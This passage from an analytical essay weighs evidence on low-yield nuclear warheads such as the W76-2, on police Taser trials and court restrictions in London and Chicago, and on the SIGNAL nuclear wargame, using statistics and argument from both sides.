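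The second Trump administration supports the missile but left it out of its fiscal 2027 budget request. Brandon Williams, who runs the agency that builds the warheads, said that money from an earlier budget process was keeping the warhead ahead of schedule and that he expected to ask for more in fiscal 2028 (ExchangeMonitor, *Williams*, 2026). On November 24, 2026, Raytheon announced an agreement with the Navy to develop the missile further (Naval News, *U.S. Navy Taps Raytheon to Advance SLCM-N Nuclear Cruise Missile*, 2026). By then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Mauroni expects them to cancel the missile (*A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, 2026).

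More weapons of this kind may follow. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2026 defense bill recommended new air-launched and ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Whether there was a gap to fill

In *Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons Are Worth a New Look*, Harvey (2017), a former Pentagon official, illustrates the supporters' case with a hypothetical war. While attacking a Baltic member of NATO, Russia fires a small nuclear weapon at a European port. Few people die, but American reinforcements can't land. Harvey asks whether Russia would believe that the United States would respond with warheads of several hundred kilotons. If not, Russia might expect to get away with the strike, and that expectation could encourage it to start the war.

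The problem is worse if Russia cares more than the United States about who controls the Baltic. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech to American officers, Colby (2026) warned that an opponent fighting near its own territory may see the stakes as more immediate than Americans do. A threat that would put American cities at risk is then hard to believe, while a threat to fire one small warhead is more credible.

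Critics reply that the United States already had low-yield warheads. The Federation of American Scientists counted about 1,000 weapons with low-yield settings. According to Physics Today, these included roughly 150 bombs in Europe with yields as low as 0.3 kilotons and about 500 air-launched cruise missiles with yields as low as 5 kilotons. Hyten told reporters in March 2017 that he was "very comfortable" with the options he had. A year later, after work on the new administration's review, he told Congress that he strongly agreed with the need for a low-yield weapon.

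Supporters answer that all the older low-yield weapons need an aircraft, which Russian air defences might shoot down, and that American bombers don't normally stand armed and ready. Ford's department argued that if the aircraft could get through only by overwhelming those defences, the response would no longer look limited. A submarine is always at sea, and its missiles are very hard to stop. The United States could also fire one without asking permission from the European countries that host its bombs. That makes approval easier to get, which critics could reasonably count as a drawback, since a reluctant ally can restrain the United States.

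Speed is the weakest part of the supporters' answer. Mauroni, writing about the cruise missile and China, asks "what's the rush?" China seems unlikely to risk a nuclear strike because American bombers would need a day or two to reply. The worry that the bombers might not survive or get through is more serious. Even so, a new warhead that only makes an existing option more reliable probably raises American willingness to respond by much less than the jump from 5 to 40 percent. That would reduce both the benefit supporters claim and the danger critics fear.

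Nobody has established that Russia believed in a gap. The 2018 review attributed to Russia a strategy of "escalate to de-escalate", using a small nuclear weapon early so that the other side gives up. Many scholars doubt that this is Russian doctrine, though Russia has practised early nuclear use in exercises. The Federation of American Scientists found no firm evidence that the yield of American warheads affects Russian decisions. Some critics add that if Russia is merely mistaken about American resolve, the United States could correct it by restating its commitment to its allies. Harvey would answer that deterrence depends on what the opponent believes, and that restating the commitment may not persuade a government that already doubts American promises.

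The calculation changes considerably if Russia's belief was mistaken. Suppose the United States would always have responded to 40 percent of challenges, but Russia thought the figure was 5 percent. The new warhead corrects Russia's belief without changing American willingness to respond. With a 20 percent chance of a challenge, the chance of American use was already 8 percent before the warhead, and any fall in challenges reduces it.

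Colby gave a different account in August 2026. He said that large strategic options might well lead a president to say "No". In other remarks, quoted by Klippenstein (2026) in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, he wanted limited strikes that a president could "plausibly authorize". If presidents would refuse to use the large weapons, an opponent who expects them to refuse is right, and small weapons deter by making presidents more willing to act. Nuclear use then becomes rarer only if challenges fall by enough to outweigh that greater willingness. Supporters who say both that the new weapons fix a real reluctance and that they don't make American use any easier are combining two arguments that conflict.

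### Whose threshold

The 2018 review said that the W76-2 would not "lower the nuclear threshold". Critics think it would, because officials will find it easier to consider using a small warhead. Ford's department replied that it was trying only to make an opponent's decision harder, not to make American use easier. Harvey and others point to the Cold War, when the United States had thousands of tactical warheads and used none.

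The Federation of American Scientists accuses the review of a double standard for arguing that Russia's low-yield weapons lower the threshold for nuclear use and make nuclear war more likely, while American ones raise the threshold.

The charge is fair, but the claim can still make sense, because a small warhead can lower the threshold for nuclear use in the country that owns it and raise it in the country that faces it. Supporters are talking about Russia's threshold both when they discuss Russia's weapons and when they discuss the W76-2, which is why Ford could write that the W76-2 "raises the adversary's nuclear threshold". They say much less about how either side's weapons affect the American threshold.

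Russia could use the same reasoning to defend its own arsenal. Critics of the review argue that Russia might use nuclear weapons first because it couldn't win a conventional war against the United States, and a country in that position can say that its small warheads deter stronger enemies. Supporters can reply that Russia would fire first to keep what it had seized, while the United States would fire only in response. This would be more convincing if the United States had promised not to use the W76-2 first, but it has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and the review called for more options for answering "nuclear or non-nuclear strategic attack". In their August 2026 remarks, Colby and the commander of the nuclear forces gave little indication of whether new tactical weapons would be for starting a nuclear exchange or for answering one.

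The Federation of American Scientists suspects, but doesn't prove, that American planners' most likely targets for the low-yield W76-2 warhead are in North Korea or Iran. The temptation to use a small warhead would presumably be greatest against a country that could do little in return, and the case for the W76-2 as an answer to Russia doesn't address that temptation.

Another objection is that a small warhead weakens deterrence because an opponent has less to fear from it, as in the case where the opponent's expected loss from a challenge fell from 5 units to 4. Ford's department replied that the United States has no policy of answering a small attack with a small weapon, and that the whole arsenal would remain available. The opponent would then face the risk of a small strike in addition to the existing risk of a large one. That is a good reply unless the small warhead becomes the response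 everyone expects.

### Telling a small warhead from a large one

A Trident missile looks the same in flight whether it carries a single 5-kiloton warhead or several of 455 kilotons. Strategists call this the discrimination problem. In a war, Russia would detect a launch and have to decide within minutes whether it was a limited strike or the start of a much larger attack. If Russia assumed it was the larger attack, it might launch its own strategic missiles before the American one landed.

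One reply from supporters is that Russia can't tell the yield of a bomb on an American aircraft either, and has lived with that for decades. Perkovich (2020), in *Critiquing the State Department’s Nuclear Posture Clarification*, thinks this is probably correct but finds it "more like an argument for nuclear disarmament than anything else". The comparison with aircraft also leaves out flight time. A bomber takes hours to arrive, while Harvey praises ballistic missiles because they can strike anywhere within tens of minutes.

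Britain is a closer comparison because it already puts low-yield warheads on Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the United States. Supporters say that nobody ever warned that Russia would misread a British launch. The lack of warnings may mean that the problem is minor, or that few people had thought about it.

Ford's department also said Russia had good reason to know that some American missiles carry small warheads, because American officials had said so and the New START treaty let Russia check how many warheads each missile carried. The treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would keep to its main limits as long as the United States did, but that promise does not provide for inspections. Even when the treaty was in force, Russia could not have used warhead counts to identify an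 incoming missile.

The best reply is that Russia could wait to see what a single missile did, even without knowing its yield. Russia's radars should be able to tell one missile from a hundred, and one missile can't destroy an arsenal that includes many mobile launchers. A country that had used a small nuclear weapon to avoid an all-out war would have no reason to start one over a single launch. Perkovich, who disagrees with much of the State Department's paper, finds this argument more persuasive than the others.

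This reply is less reassuring if Russian leaders think the missile is aimed at them. One missile can't destroy Russia's nuclear forces, but it might kill the people who command them. Harvey recommends low-yield ballistic missiles partly because they could threaten the mobile command posts that enemy leaders value. The reply also depends on Russia's warning system working well during a war and on its operators trusting it. The discrimination problem looks smaller than critics first suggested, but its size depends heavily on the target, and the government has not named any targets.

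The proposed cruise missile poses a similar problem, because the Navy regularly fires conventional cruise missiles and an opponent might mistake one for a nuclear attack. An opponent can at least recognise a submarine-launched ballistic missile as nuclear, even without knowing its yield, as long as the United States puts no conventional warheads on such missiles.

### Whether a limited war would stay limited

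Critics say no one could control a nuclear war once it had started. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) opposes new tactical weapons, arguing that they would increase the risk of nuclear war, and quotes Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mauroni thinks a limited exchange with Russia or China would inevitably grow into a strategic one.

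Ford's department conceded that "nobody knows what would happen in a nuclear war," but argued that a massive response to a limited attack would be even more likely to lead to catastrophe. Perkovich accepts this claim about a massive response, and it is hard to dispute. The department also argued that without limited options further escalation would be a "certainty", but a president could answer a small nuclear strike with conventional weapons. Hyten said in 2017 that the existing plans ran "from conventional all the way up to large-scale nuke". In many situations, the relevant comparison is between a small nuclear response and a conventional one, and Ford's department spent little time on it.

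Harvey adds that American opinions about escalation matter less than Russian ones. If Russia were convinced that any nuclear use would end in all-out war, it would never try a limited strike, and the United States would not need a low-yield warhead to deter one. He thinks Russia's exercises and weapons suggest that it believes it could control escalation. But he is then asking the United States to prepare for a limited nuclear war that perhaps only Russia believes is possible. If Russia is wrong, a small American response would lead to all-out war anyway.

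Schelling's point complicates this. Ford's department described uncertainty about escalation as part of the deterrent, so the small warhead has to seem safe enough for a president to use and dangerous enough to frighten an opponent. It could meet both requirements, since a 20 percent risk of all-out war might frighten an aggressor while still looking better to a president than defeat. But if supporters make the weapon more credible by promising that its use would stay limited, they also make it somewhat less frightening.

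Perkovich asks why the United States needs thousands of large warheads if small ones are the more credible and more lawful deterrent. He proposes that the United States and Russia negotiate away most of the large ones, which neither camp was looking for. He sees little to gain from withdrawing the W76-2, since it was already at sea and allies didn't seem to mind.

### Three disputed quantities

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose, as before, that the chance of a challenge starts at 20 percent and that the small warhead raises the chance of a nuclear response to a challenge from 5 to 40 percent. Suppose also that a response with a large warhead leads to all-out war 80 percent of the time, and that an unanswered challenge never does. The table shows how rare challenges would have to become for the small warhead to reduce each danger.

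| Danger | Before the small warhead | After, if challenges stay at 20% | Challenges must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear use | 1% | 8% | 2.5% |
| All-out war, if 80% of small responses escalate | 0.8% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| All-out war, if 40% do | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5% |
| All-out war, if 10% do | 0.8% | 0.8% | 20% |

If small strikes escalate almost as often as large ones, building the W76-2 is justified only if it makes challenges nearly disappear. If they escalate an eighth as often, a slight fall in challenges is enough, even though American nuclear use would become far more common. Two people who disagree only about how often small strikes escalate could therefore disagree about whether to build the weapon.

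How much the number of challenges would fall depends mainly on why an opponent would make one. Supporters think Russia would risk firing a small nuclear weapon because it expected to win, and that better American options would weaken that expectation. Many critics instead describe a Russia that is losing a conventional war and fears for its survival. A government in that position may fire regardless of what the United States has on its submarines. In that case, a new warhead would barely change the number of challenges and would mostly affect what happened after one.

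The rise in willingness to respond is just as uncertain, and supporters disagree about whether they want one. It is easier to study, though. Researchers can use wargames such as the online game SIGNAL to compare what players do with and without low-yield weapons, but they can't count the attacks that a warhead prevented.

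## Field trials and policy changes involving police Tasers

Police use of force is much easier to count, because officers use force every day and usually have to report it. This lets researchers compare what officers do with and without Tasers. In London, researchers randomly chose which shifts would have a Taser.

### The City of London trial

The City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district, was the first force in England and Wales to test giving Tasers to frontline officers more widely. Its chiefs let Barak Ariel, a Cambridge criminologist, turn the rollout into an experiment. Between June 2016 and June 2017, his team randomly chose 400 frontline shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts on which nobody carried one. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents during the study.

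Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) report in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* that officers with Tasers used force 48 percent more often than officers on shifts without them. Officers who had no Taser but worked alongside someone who did used force 19 percent more often, and the increase across the whole police force was 23 percent. "Force" included restraint, handcuffing and CS spray, a kind of tear gas, and hardly any of it involved a Taser. According to the University of Cambridge, officers drew a Taser nine times during the study and fired one twice.

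Most of the extra force seems to have come from officers who had no Taser. If the 23 percent is a weighted average of the other two figures, Taser carriers accounted for about a seventh of the force used, and their colleagues for more than two-thirds of the increase. Officers hardly ever used the Tasers, yet total use of force rose by almost a quarter. A model in which an officer picks the least burdensome option can't produce that result, because in it a weapon that nobody uses changes nothing.

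Ariel's explanation is the weapons effect, a tendency for the sight of a weapon to make people more aggressive. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz first showed it in a 1967 laboratory experiment in which people gave electric shocks while a rifle was in the room. Ariel says researchers have replicated it 78 times. On this account, a suspect who notices a Taser becomes more hostile, and the officers respond with more force, whether or not they are the ones carrying Tasers. Ariel expects the effect to be strongest in serious or violent offenders, especially young men.

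He offers evidence that the hostility started with the suspects. Suspects assaulted officers six times on shifts with a Taser and three times on shifts without one. Injuries to suspects did not increase, and the public made five complaints about the Taser shifts and nine about the others. The counts of assaults and complaints are too small to be strong evidence. If assaults and complaints were equally likely on both kinds of shift, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time for assaults and about four times in ten for complaints.

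### The Police Federation's objections

Ché Donald, vice chair of the Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents rank-and-file officers, challenged the trial in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. He said that the City force was small and unusual, with fewer than 700 officers, while other forces dealt with several thousand incidents a day. He called the number of assaults tiny. He also said that controllers choose officers with Tasers for more dangerous incidents, so those officers naturally meet more violence.

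Donald is right about the assaults, but the 48 percent figure is based on much more common events and is statistically significant. If the police force is unusual, as the objection says, that mainly limits where the result applies. Officers in a business district may deal with many people who rarely see a police weapon, and a Taser might provoke less reaction in a town where officers break up fights every weekend.

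Donald's point about dangerous incidents is the most serious, because the researchers randomly assigned Tasers to shifts but not to calls. If a controller sent the Taser carrier to the roughest calls, that officer would use more force even if the weapon provoked nobody. But colleagues on the same shift would then get fewer rough calls and use less force, so the total would stay about the same. In the trial, both the colleagues' use of force and the total rose. His explanation still works if shifts with a Taser took on dangerous calls that they would otherwise have left to a specialist unit.

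The officers' confidence could also explain the result. An officer may be quicker to grab someone when a Taser is nearby as backup in case the person fights. Ariel concedes that the trial doesn't show how the people involved made their decisions.

As a remedy, he suggests hiding the Tasers, which would be fairly cheap and shouldn't make them less useful. It would also help to test the explanation. If the sight of a Taser provokes people, hiding it should reduce the extra force, but if carrying one makes officers bolder, hiding it should make little difference. After the trial, the City force considered changing the holster or where officers wear it, and several other forces were interested in repeating the study.

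The Federation wanted a much larger study before anyone hid Tasers, because it considers them a visible deterrent. Donald said that in 85 percent of incidents involving a Taser, officers end the matter by "red dotting" the person, or aiming the weapon's laser at them. But that figure leaves out confrontations that got worse because a Taser was visible, and some of the people officers red-dotted might have given in to words alone.

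### Chicago's patrol officers

The City trial can show little about whether Tasers replace guns, since British police hardly ever fire guns. Chicago's police records are more informative. Ba and Grogger used freedom of information requests to obtain records of 36,112 incidents between 2005 and 2015, of which 733 involved firearms. The records leave out incidents with juvenile suspects, and officers often didn't have to report low-level force that injured nobody.

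Ba and Grogger counted each incident once, under the highest-ranked type of force used. They ranked the Taser above "intermediate" force, such as pepper spray, and below "major" force, such as punches, kicks and baton blows. If an officer sprayed a man and then used a Taser on him, the incident counted only as a Taser incident. The records therefore can't show whether an officer used a Taser instead of pepper spray or in addition to it.

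Sergeants, who had Tasers throughout, served as the comparison group. But before March 2010 a patrol officer could call a sergeant to bring a Taser, so the sergeants' figures partly reflected what patrol officers needed. Ba and Grogger therefore counted only those sergeants' incidents at which no patrol officers were present. The next table gives their estimates of how the new Tasers changed patrol officers' use of force, in incidents per 100 officers a month. "No force" means officers relied on talking or their mere presence.

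| Highest type of force | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| No force | −0.025 | −0.108 |
| Minor force | −0.064 | −0.102 |
| Intermediate force | −0.143 | −0.516 |
| Taser | +0.518 | +0.511 |
| Major force | −0.023 | −0.139 |
| Firearm | +0.021 | −0.016 |
| All incidents | +0.277 | −0.378 |

In the first period, there were 0.518 more Taser incidents per 100 officers a month but only 0.277 more use-of-force incidents in total, an increase of just over 10 percent. The best estimate is therefore that somewhat under half of the Taser uses replaced another kind of force and the rest were additional. This estimate is rough, because the increase in the total has a standard error of 0.168. The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the total, which would mean that every Taser use replaced another kind of force, to a rise of about 0.6, which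 would mean that none did.

The force that Tasers replaced was mostly milder. About nine-tenths of the reductions in other kinds of force were in categories that Chicago ranked below the Taser, though the evidence for each reduction was weak. Critics of Tasers worry about both effects seen here, that officers used force more often and that some used a Taser instead of milder force.

### What happened after the retraining

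Ba and Grogger estimate that after Chicago retrained its officers in late 2012, Tasers reduced total use-of-force incidents by 0.378 per 100 officers a month, about 14 percent of the earlier level. This looks like good evidence that training can lead officers to use Tasers in place of other force rather than in addition to it.

Substitution alone doesn't fit the estimates for this period, though. Taser incidents rose by 0.511, while all other incidents together fell by about 0.88. Each incident counts only once, so a Taser incident can replace at most one incident of another kind, and something else must account for the remaining 0.37. Perhaps people gave in more readily to patrol officers who had Tasers, so there was nothing to report. But the average number of incidents in each group suggests a more ordinary explanation.

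| Incidents per 100 officers a month | Before March 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | From September 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, all incidents | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Sergeants, all incidents | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

Patrol officers' total rose from 2.59 to 3.12, then fell to 2.63, for a net increase of 0.04. The sergeants' total rose by 0.41 over the same years. Ba and Grogger's method assumes that, without the new Tasers, patrol officers' total would also have risen by 0.41, to about 3.00. The Tasers' estimated effect is the difference between that figure and the actual 2.63, a reduction of 0.37 that comes entirely from the rise among sergeants.

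The assumption has some support, because the gap between the two groups' totals showed no detectable trend in the years before March 2010. But this result depends on measuring the gap as a number of incidents. When Ba and Grogger modeled proportional changes instead, 7 of their 13 outcomes failed the test for similar earlier trends, compared with 1 of 13 in their preferred model.

The sergeants also went through the retraining, after which they and the patrol officers both cut their Taser use by 0.29 incidents per 100 officers a month. The sergeants' use of other kinds of force rose by 0.45, as one might expect if they were replacing their Tasers, but the patrol officers' use of other force fell by 0.20. These opposite changes make it hard to say whether Taser use in Chicago typically replaced other kinds of force.

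After the retraining, patrol officers' Taser use fell by more than half, their total use of force returned almost to its old level, and their injuries kept falling. This suggests that they could have done without many of the early Taser uses, which agrees with the estimate that over half were additional. But crime or reporting may also have changed, and without a good comparison group nobody can tell how much of the fall in Taser use was due to the retraining.

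### Guns and injuries

Several large American police departments have bought more Tasers, hoping to shoot fewer people. Ba and Grogger found no detectable change in firearm use in either period they studied. Their later article, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), reports the same for Chicago's Taser policy as a whole.

Failing to detect a fall in firearm use does not show that there was none. Before the change, patrol officers had about 0.05 firearm incidents per 100 officers a month. The estimate for the second period is a fall of 0.016 with a standard error of 0.014, which is compatible with firearm use falling by four-fifths or rising by a fifth. The first period gives better evidence against a large benefit, because the estimate is an increase and the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about a sixth.

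A training exercise gave a much more favourable result. When officers faced potentially lethal resistance, 17 of the 32 without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 with Tasers, a statistically significant difference. So officers can use a Taser in place of a gun, at least in an exercise. In real encounters they may have less time, or be too far away for the Taser's wires to reach.

The Police Executive Research Forum, an American organisation of police leaders, compared seven agencies that had adopted Tasers with six similar ones that had not (Taylor, Woods and colleagues, 2012, *Comparing Safety Outcomes in Police Use-Of-Force Cases for Law Enforcement Agencies*). *Evaluation of Less-Lethal Technologies on Police Use-of-Force Outcomes in 13 Sites* describes the data, which cover every incident of force over set periods between 1992 and 2007. Ba and Grogger report that the comparison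 found no significant effect on firearm use, but it seems to have included only about 100 firearm incidents. Agencies that choose to buy Tasers may also differ from those that don't in ways that matching misses.

The evidence on injuries to officers is stronger. In Chicago, the share of patrol officers' incidents in which an officer was hurt fell from 32 percent to 25 percent after the Tasers arrived. In the second period, Ba and Grogger estimate 0.225 fewer officer injuries per 100 officers a month. The decline among patrol officers accounts for 0.16 of that 0.225, so this result depends much less on the sergeants than the result for total force does.

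Civilian injuries, by contrast, did not change detectably, either per incident or in total. The injury rates for different kinds of force in Chicago may explain why.

| Highest type of force | Incidents that injured an officer | Incidents that injured the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate force | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| Taser | 16.5% | 36.9% |
| Major force | 53.6% | 41.0% |

By these rates, replacing a baton with a Taser greatly reduces the officer's risk of injury and slightly reduces the subject's. Replacing pepper spray with a Taser also protects the officer but makes an injury to the subject more likely. The comparison is rough, because officers use different kinds of force on different people and the department withheld information on how serious the injuries were. Still, it is consistent with the finding that Tasers at first mostly replaced milder force.

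The injury rate also depends on what counts as an injury. A 2015 study that Ba and Grogger cite found an injury rate from Tasers of 81 percent when it counted the small wounds from the probes, and 32 percent when it did not. Chicago's rate is close to the lower figure, so its officers probably didn't count those wounds. Someone who counts them will think that Tasers injure far more people than most other kinds of force.

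### Courts that restricted Tasers

A court can make a Taser less usable, without changing the device, by limiting when officers may use it. In the United States, each regional federal appeals court decides when a Taser shock counts as excessive force in its group of states. In December 2009 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that officers need a reason to think a suspect is dangerous before using a Taser. Police Magazine's *Federal Judges Set Standard for TASER Use, Specify Believable Threat* (2009) reported that disobeying orders or acting erratically is not enough. In January 2016 the Fourth Circuit, which covers five states from Maryland to South Carolina, ruled that officers may use a Taser only when there is an "immediate danger", and not on someone who resists but is stationary and non-violent.

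If Tasers prevent shootings, restricting them should lead to more shootings. Monroe, Hatz and Eck (2025) tested this in *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force*, a short article in the Journal of Politics. They compared the number of civilians police shot dead before and after court rulings on Tasers, using a version of difference-in-differences that allows for rulings in different places and years. Fatal shootings increased where courts became more restrictive.

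The timing of court rulings makes this a reasonable test. A case usually takes years to reach an appeals court, so a ruling probably isn't a response to that year's shootings. The main limitation is that the country has only twelve regional circuits and each ruling affects every state in its circuit at once, so a study with hundreds of yearly observations may still depend on a handful of decisions. If one of those decisions came just before an unrelated rise in shootings, it could change the result considerably.

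Research on the 2016 ruling is consistent with this. In *A comparative interrupted time-series assessing the impact of the Armstrong decision*, Boehme, Kaminski and Leasure (2022) looked at all shootings by officers, fatal or not. Monthly and weekly shootings rose in the Fourth Circuit after the ruling, while weekly shootings fell in comparable states elsewhere. A national trend therefore can't explain the rise, but some other change in the Fourth Circuit's five states could.

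It isn't obvious how the ruling could have led to more shootings, because it prevents officers from using Tasers on stationary, non-violent people, whom they may not shoot either. Early shocks may have ended confrontations that now become dangerous. Officers may also have stopped using Tasers even where the ruling allows them.

*South Carolina 2017 Law Enforcement Census* (Kaminski and Boehme, 2022), which analysed survey answers from 61 of the larger police agencies in the Fourth Circuit, supports the second possibility. A captain in a North Carolina sheriff's office wrote that a number of deputies had asked not to carry a Taser, and that several said they would probably never use one again. A lieutenant in another department wrote that officers feared discipline. In such agencies, a rule against using Tasers in minor incidents has made officers reluctant to use them in serious ones too.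 If an officer has more reason to avoid using a Taser in every situation, she will use her gun more often.

The agencies' answers also suggest what officers used instead. Forty-six percent of agencies reported more physical force without a weapon and 15 percent reported more pepper spray. Only 7 percent reported more use of firearms, while about nine in ten saw no change in firearm use. This doesn't contradict the research on shootings, because at the rate in Chicago's records, an agency with 200 officers would have about one firearm incident a year, and its chief would be unlikely to notice an increase of a fifth. The agencies also gave impressions, more than two years after the ruling.

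*Evaluating the 4th Circuit's decision to limit officer use of Tasers* (Boehme, Martin and Kaminski, 2022) used incident records and found that officers used and threatened to use Tasers less often after the ruling, and threatened people with guns more often. Injuries to suspects fell, but police shootings were too rare to analyse. The ruling may have spared many people a minor injury while a few more died, so injury counts alone can't show whether it was an improvement.

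### Rules, training and reporting

Police departments write their own rules on force, usually as a "use-of-force continuum" that ranks types of force and sets the level of resistance that justifies each. After the 2016 ruling, 48 percent of the agencies in the Fourth Circuit survey moved the Taser on their continuum, nearly always higher, and 80 percent changed their training.

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2023) reports, from evidence its policy brief calls "not robust", that placing the Taser higher on the use-of-force continuum is associated with less frequent Taser use but has no clear relationship with the number of suspects injured. It also reports that departments with fewer fatal shootings had less restrictive continuums overall. This fits the research on court rulings, though the causation could run the other way, since a city with many police shootings has more reason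 than most to tighten its rules.

Policy changes can also affect how much force officers report. In *Do policy and training changes influence patterns of police use of force?*, Rockwell, Bishopp and Orrick (2020) studied a large police department in the American Southwest that changed its Taser policy and introduced de-escalation training in mid-2015. Reported force increased afterwards. The department made both changes at once and there was no control group, so the study can't separate their effects. Officers may also have reported more of the force they used because they had just been trained.

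Before-and-after counts from single departments have the same weakness. Ba and Grogger mention that after police adopted Tasers, use-of-force incidents rose sharply in Orlando, Florida, but fell in Austin, Texas. The Austin figures may count the officers involved instead of the incidents.

The Home Office acknowledges this problem in its figures for England and Wales. Police recorded 812,449 uses of force in the year to March 2025, up 9 percent on the year before, which the Home Office thinks is probably due to better recording. Arrests also rose by 5 percent. Tasers featured in more than 33,000 reports, 57 fewer than the year before. That number had doubled by the year to March 2021 and has been stable since. The Home Office warns in *Police use of force statistics* that Taser figures from April 2017 onwards can't be compared with earlier ones because the recording method changed, so the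 national totals can't be used to measure what happened as Tasers first spread.

The British reports give a little evidence about lazy cop syndrome. In 65 percent of reports involving less-lethal weapons, nearly all of them Tasers, the officer recorded that the person's possession of a weapon had affected the incident. If those records are accurate, the typical case is more like a man with a knife than a drunk in a doorway. But officers write these reports partly to justify what they did, and the remaining third could include thousands of minor incidents a year.

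Officers also draw Tasers on some groups much more often than on others. Outside London, Black people were the subject of Taser reports at 4.1 times the rate of White people, relative to population. Officers discharged the weapon in 7 percent of reports involving Black people and 8 percent of those involving White people, so the disparity arises mainly before the decision to fire. The Home Office notes that population is an imperfect yardstick because it doesn't measure who comes into contact with the police. In Chicago, giving patrol officers Tasers didn't detectably change the share of incidents that involved Black or Hispanic people, so it seems to have left an existing imbalance unchanged.

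British figures provide almost no evidence on whether Tasers replace guns. The reports for the year to March 2025 include 6,884 in which officers aimed a gun and four in which they fired one. With so few shots, even a perfect substitute could prevent only four a year. The Home Office also can't link injuries to particular types of force, so it's impossible to tell from its statistics whether a Taser hurts people more or less than the force it replaces.

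### Adding Tasers and restricting them

Total force rose in both London and Chicago when frontline officers first got Tasers. In London, almost all of the increase was in handcuffing, restraint and other force without a Taser, while in Chicago it was in Taser use, and most other kinds of force fell slightly. Ariel thinks the sight of Tasers provoked people in London. If it had also done so in Chicago, other force should have risen there too.

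The difference may be due to whether officers already carried guns. Chicago officers already wore pistols, so a Taser made them look little more threatening to suspects. City of London officers on ordinary shifts had no guns, and the Taser may have made them look armed. If so, the London result is a reason for caution in police forces that mostly go without guns, and is less relevant to American ones.

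The findings on shootings are harder to reconcile. In Chicago, giving officers Tasers didn't detectably reduce gun use, but in the research on court rulings, shootings rose after Tasers became harder to use. Adding and removing an option may not have opposite effects. Officers who have relied on a Taser for years may be out of practice at calming people down or physically restraining them, so a ruling that makes them afraid to use it could leave them worse prepared than officers who never had one. The court rulings may also have coincided with something else that raised shootings.

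Alternatively, both findings may be right, and the Chicago study was too small to detect the benefit. If Tasers prevented a fifth of firearm incidents, there would be 0.01 fewer per 100 officers a month, which is less than the standard error of Ba and Grogger's estimate. That would be one fewer firearm incident for every 28 additional incidents of force, given the 0.277 additional incidents in the first period. If a shooting does 50 times as much harm as a Taser shock, as in the invented example of a city with Tasers, total harm would fall.

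Whether Tasers do more good than harm could therefore depend on an effect that researchers can't detect in eleven years of records from one of America's largest police departments. A study would need roughly 15 times as much data to have a good chance of detecting it. Research on court rulings includes many more shootings because it covers whole groups of states, but it compares places that differ in far more ways than two groups of officers in one city do.

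## Wargames and surveys on low-yield nuclear weapons

Nuclear strategists have nothing like Chicago's 36,112 incident records, so they have to study the effect of smaller warheads through simulated or hypothetical crises. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games of an online wargame called SIGNAL. In about half of the games, players had low-yield weapons as well as large ones. Adding low-yield weapons made almost no difference to nuclear use in the game, but in a survey that gave 208 people similar choices, it roughly doubled the number who recommended nuclear use.

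### The SIGNAL game

Three players run the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds, they compete to build towns and bases, gather resources such as food and oil, and keep their territory. All three have conventional forces, but only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons.

Players begin each round by placing tokens on hexagons where they might act, or want others to think they might, and laying action cards face down. Opponents can tell from the colour of a card's back that it is nuclear, but not which weapon it is or where it would land. Players then decide, in random order, which of their cards to use.

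In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroys six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had a precise low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon, and a weapon whose electromagnetic pulse disables the infrastructure on one hexagon. Players rarely used the pulse weapon, so this is mostly a comparison of games with and without the low-yield weapon. The difference in destruction between the low-yield and high-yield weapons is fairly realistic, since it is close to the difference between the W76-2 and a 90-kiloton warhead.

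Reddie and Goldblum report logistic regression coefficients, which can be exponentiated to give odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. For nuclear use of any kind, the coefficient was 0.021 (standard error 0.218), which gives an odds ratio of about 1.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 1.57.

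The next table converts the coefficients from the game and the survey into numbers of games and people.

| | Only high-yield weapons | With the new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any nuclear use | 152 of 209 (73%) | 158 of 216 (73%) |
| Games with nuclear use before the final round | 127 of 209 (61%) | 142 of 216 (66%) |
| Games with high-yield use | 149 of 209 (71%) | 149 of 216 (69%) |
| People who recommended any nuclear use | 34 of 104 (33%) | 67 of 104 (64%) |
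| People who recommended high-yield use | 34 of 104 (33%) | 21 of 104 (20%) |
| People who ranked a nuclear option first | 9 of 104 (9%) | 16 of 104 (15%) |

In games with only high-yield weapons, all nuclear use is high-yield use, so 152 and 149 should be equal. The article doesn't explain the difference, but three games are too few to matter much.

The coefficient for high-yield use was −0.110 with a standard error of 0.212, a small fall that could easily be due to chance. There was also little sign that players substituted the new weapons for high-yield ones. Of the 158 games in which players had the new weapons available and used nuclear weapons, all but about nine included a high-yield strike. However, the measure records only whether anyone used a high-yield weapon at least once, so it can't distinguish a player who fired one large weapon and three small ones from a player who fired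 four large ones.

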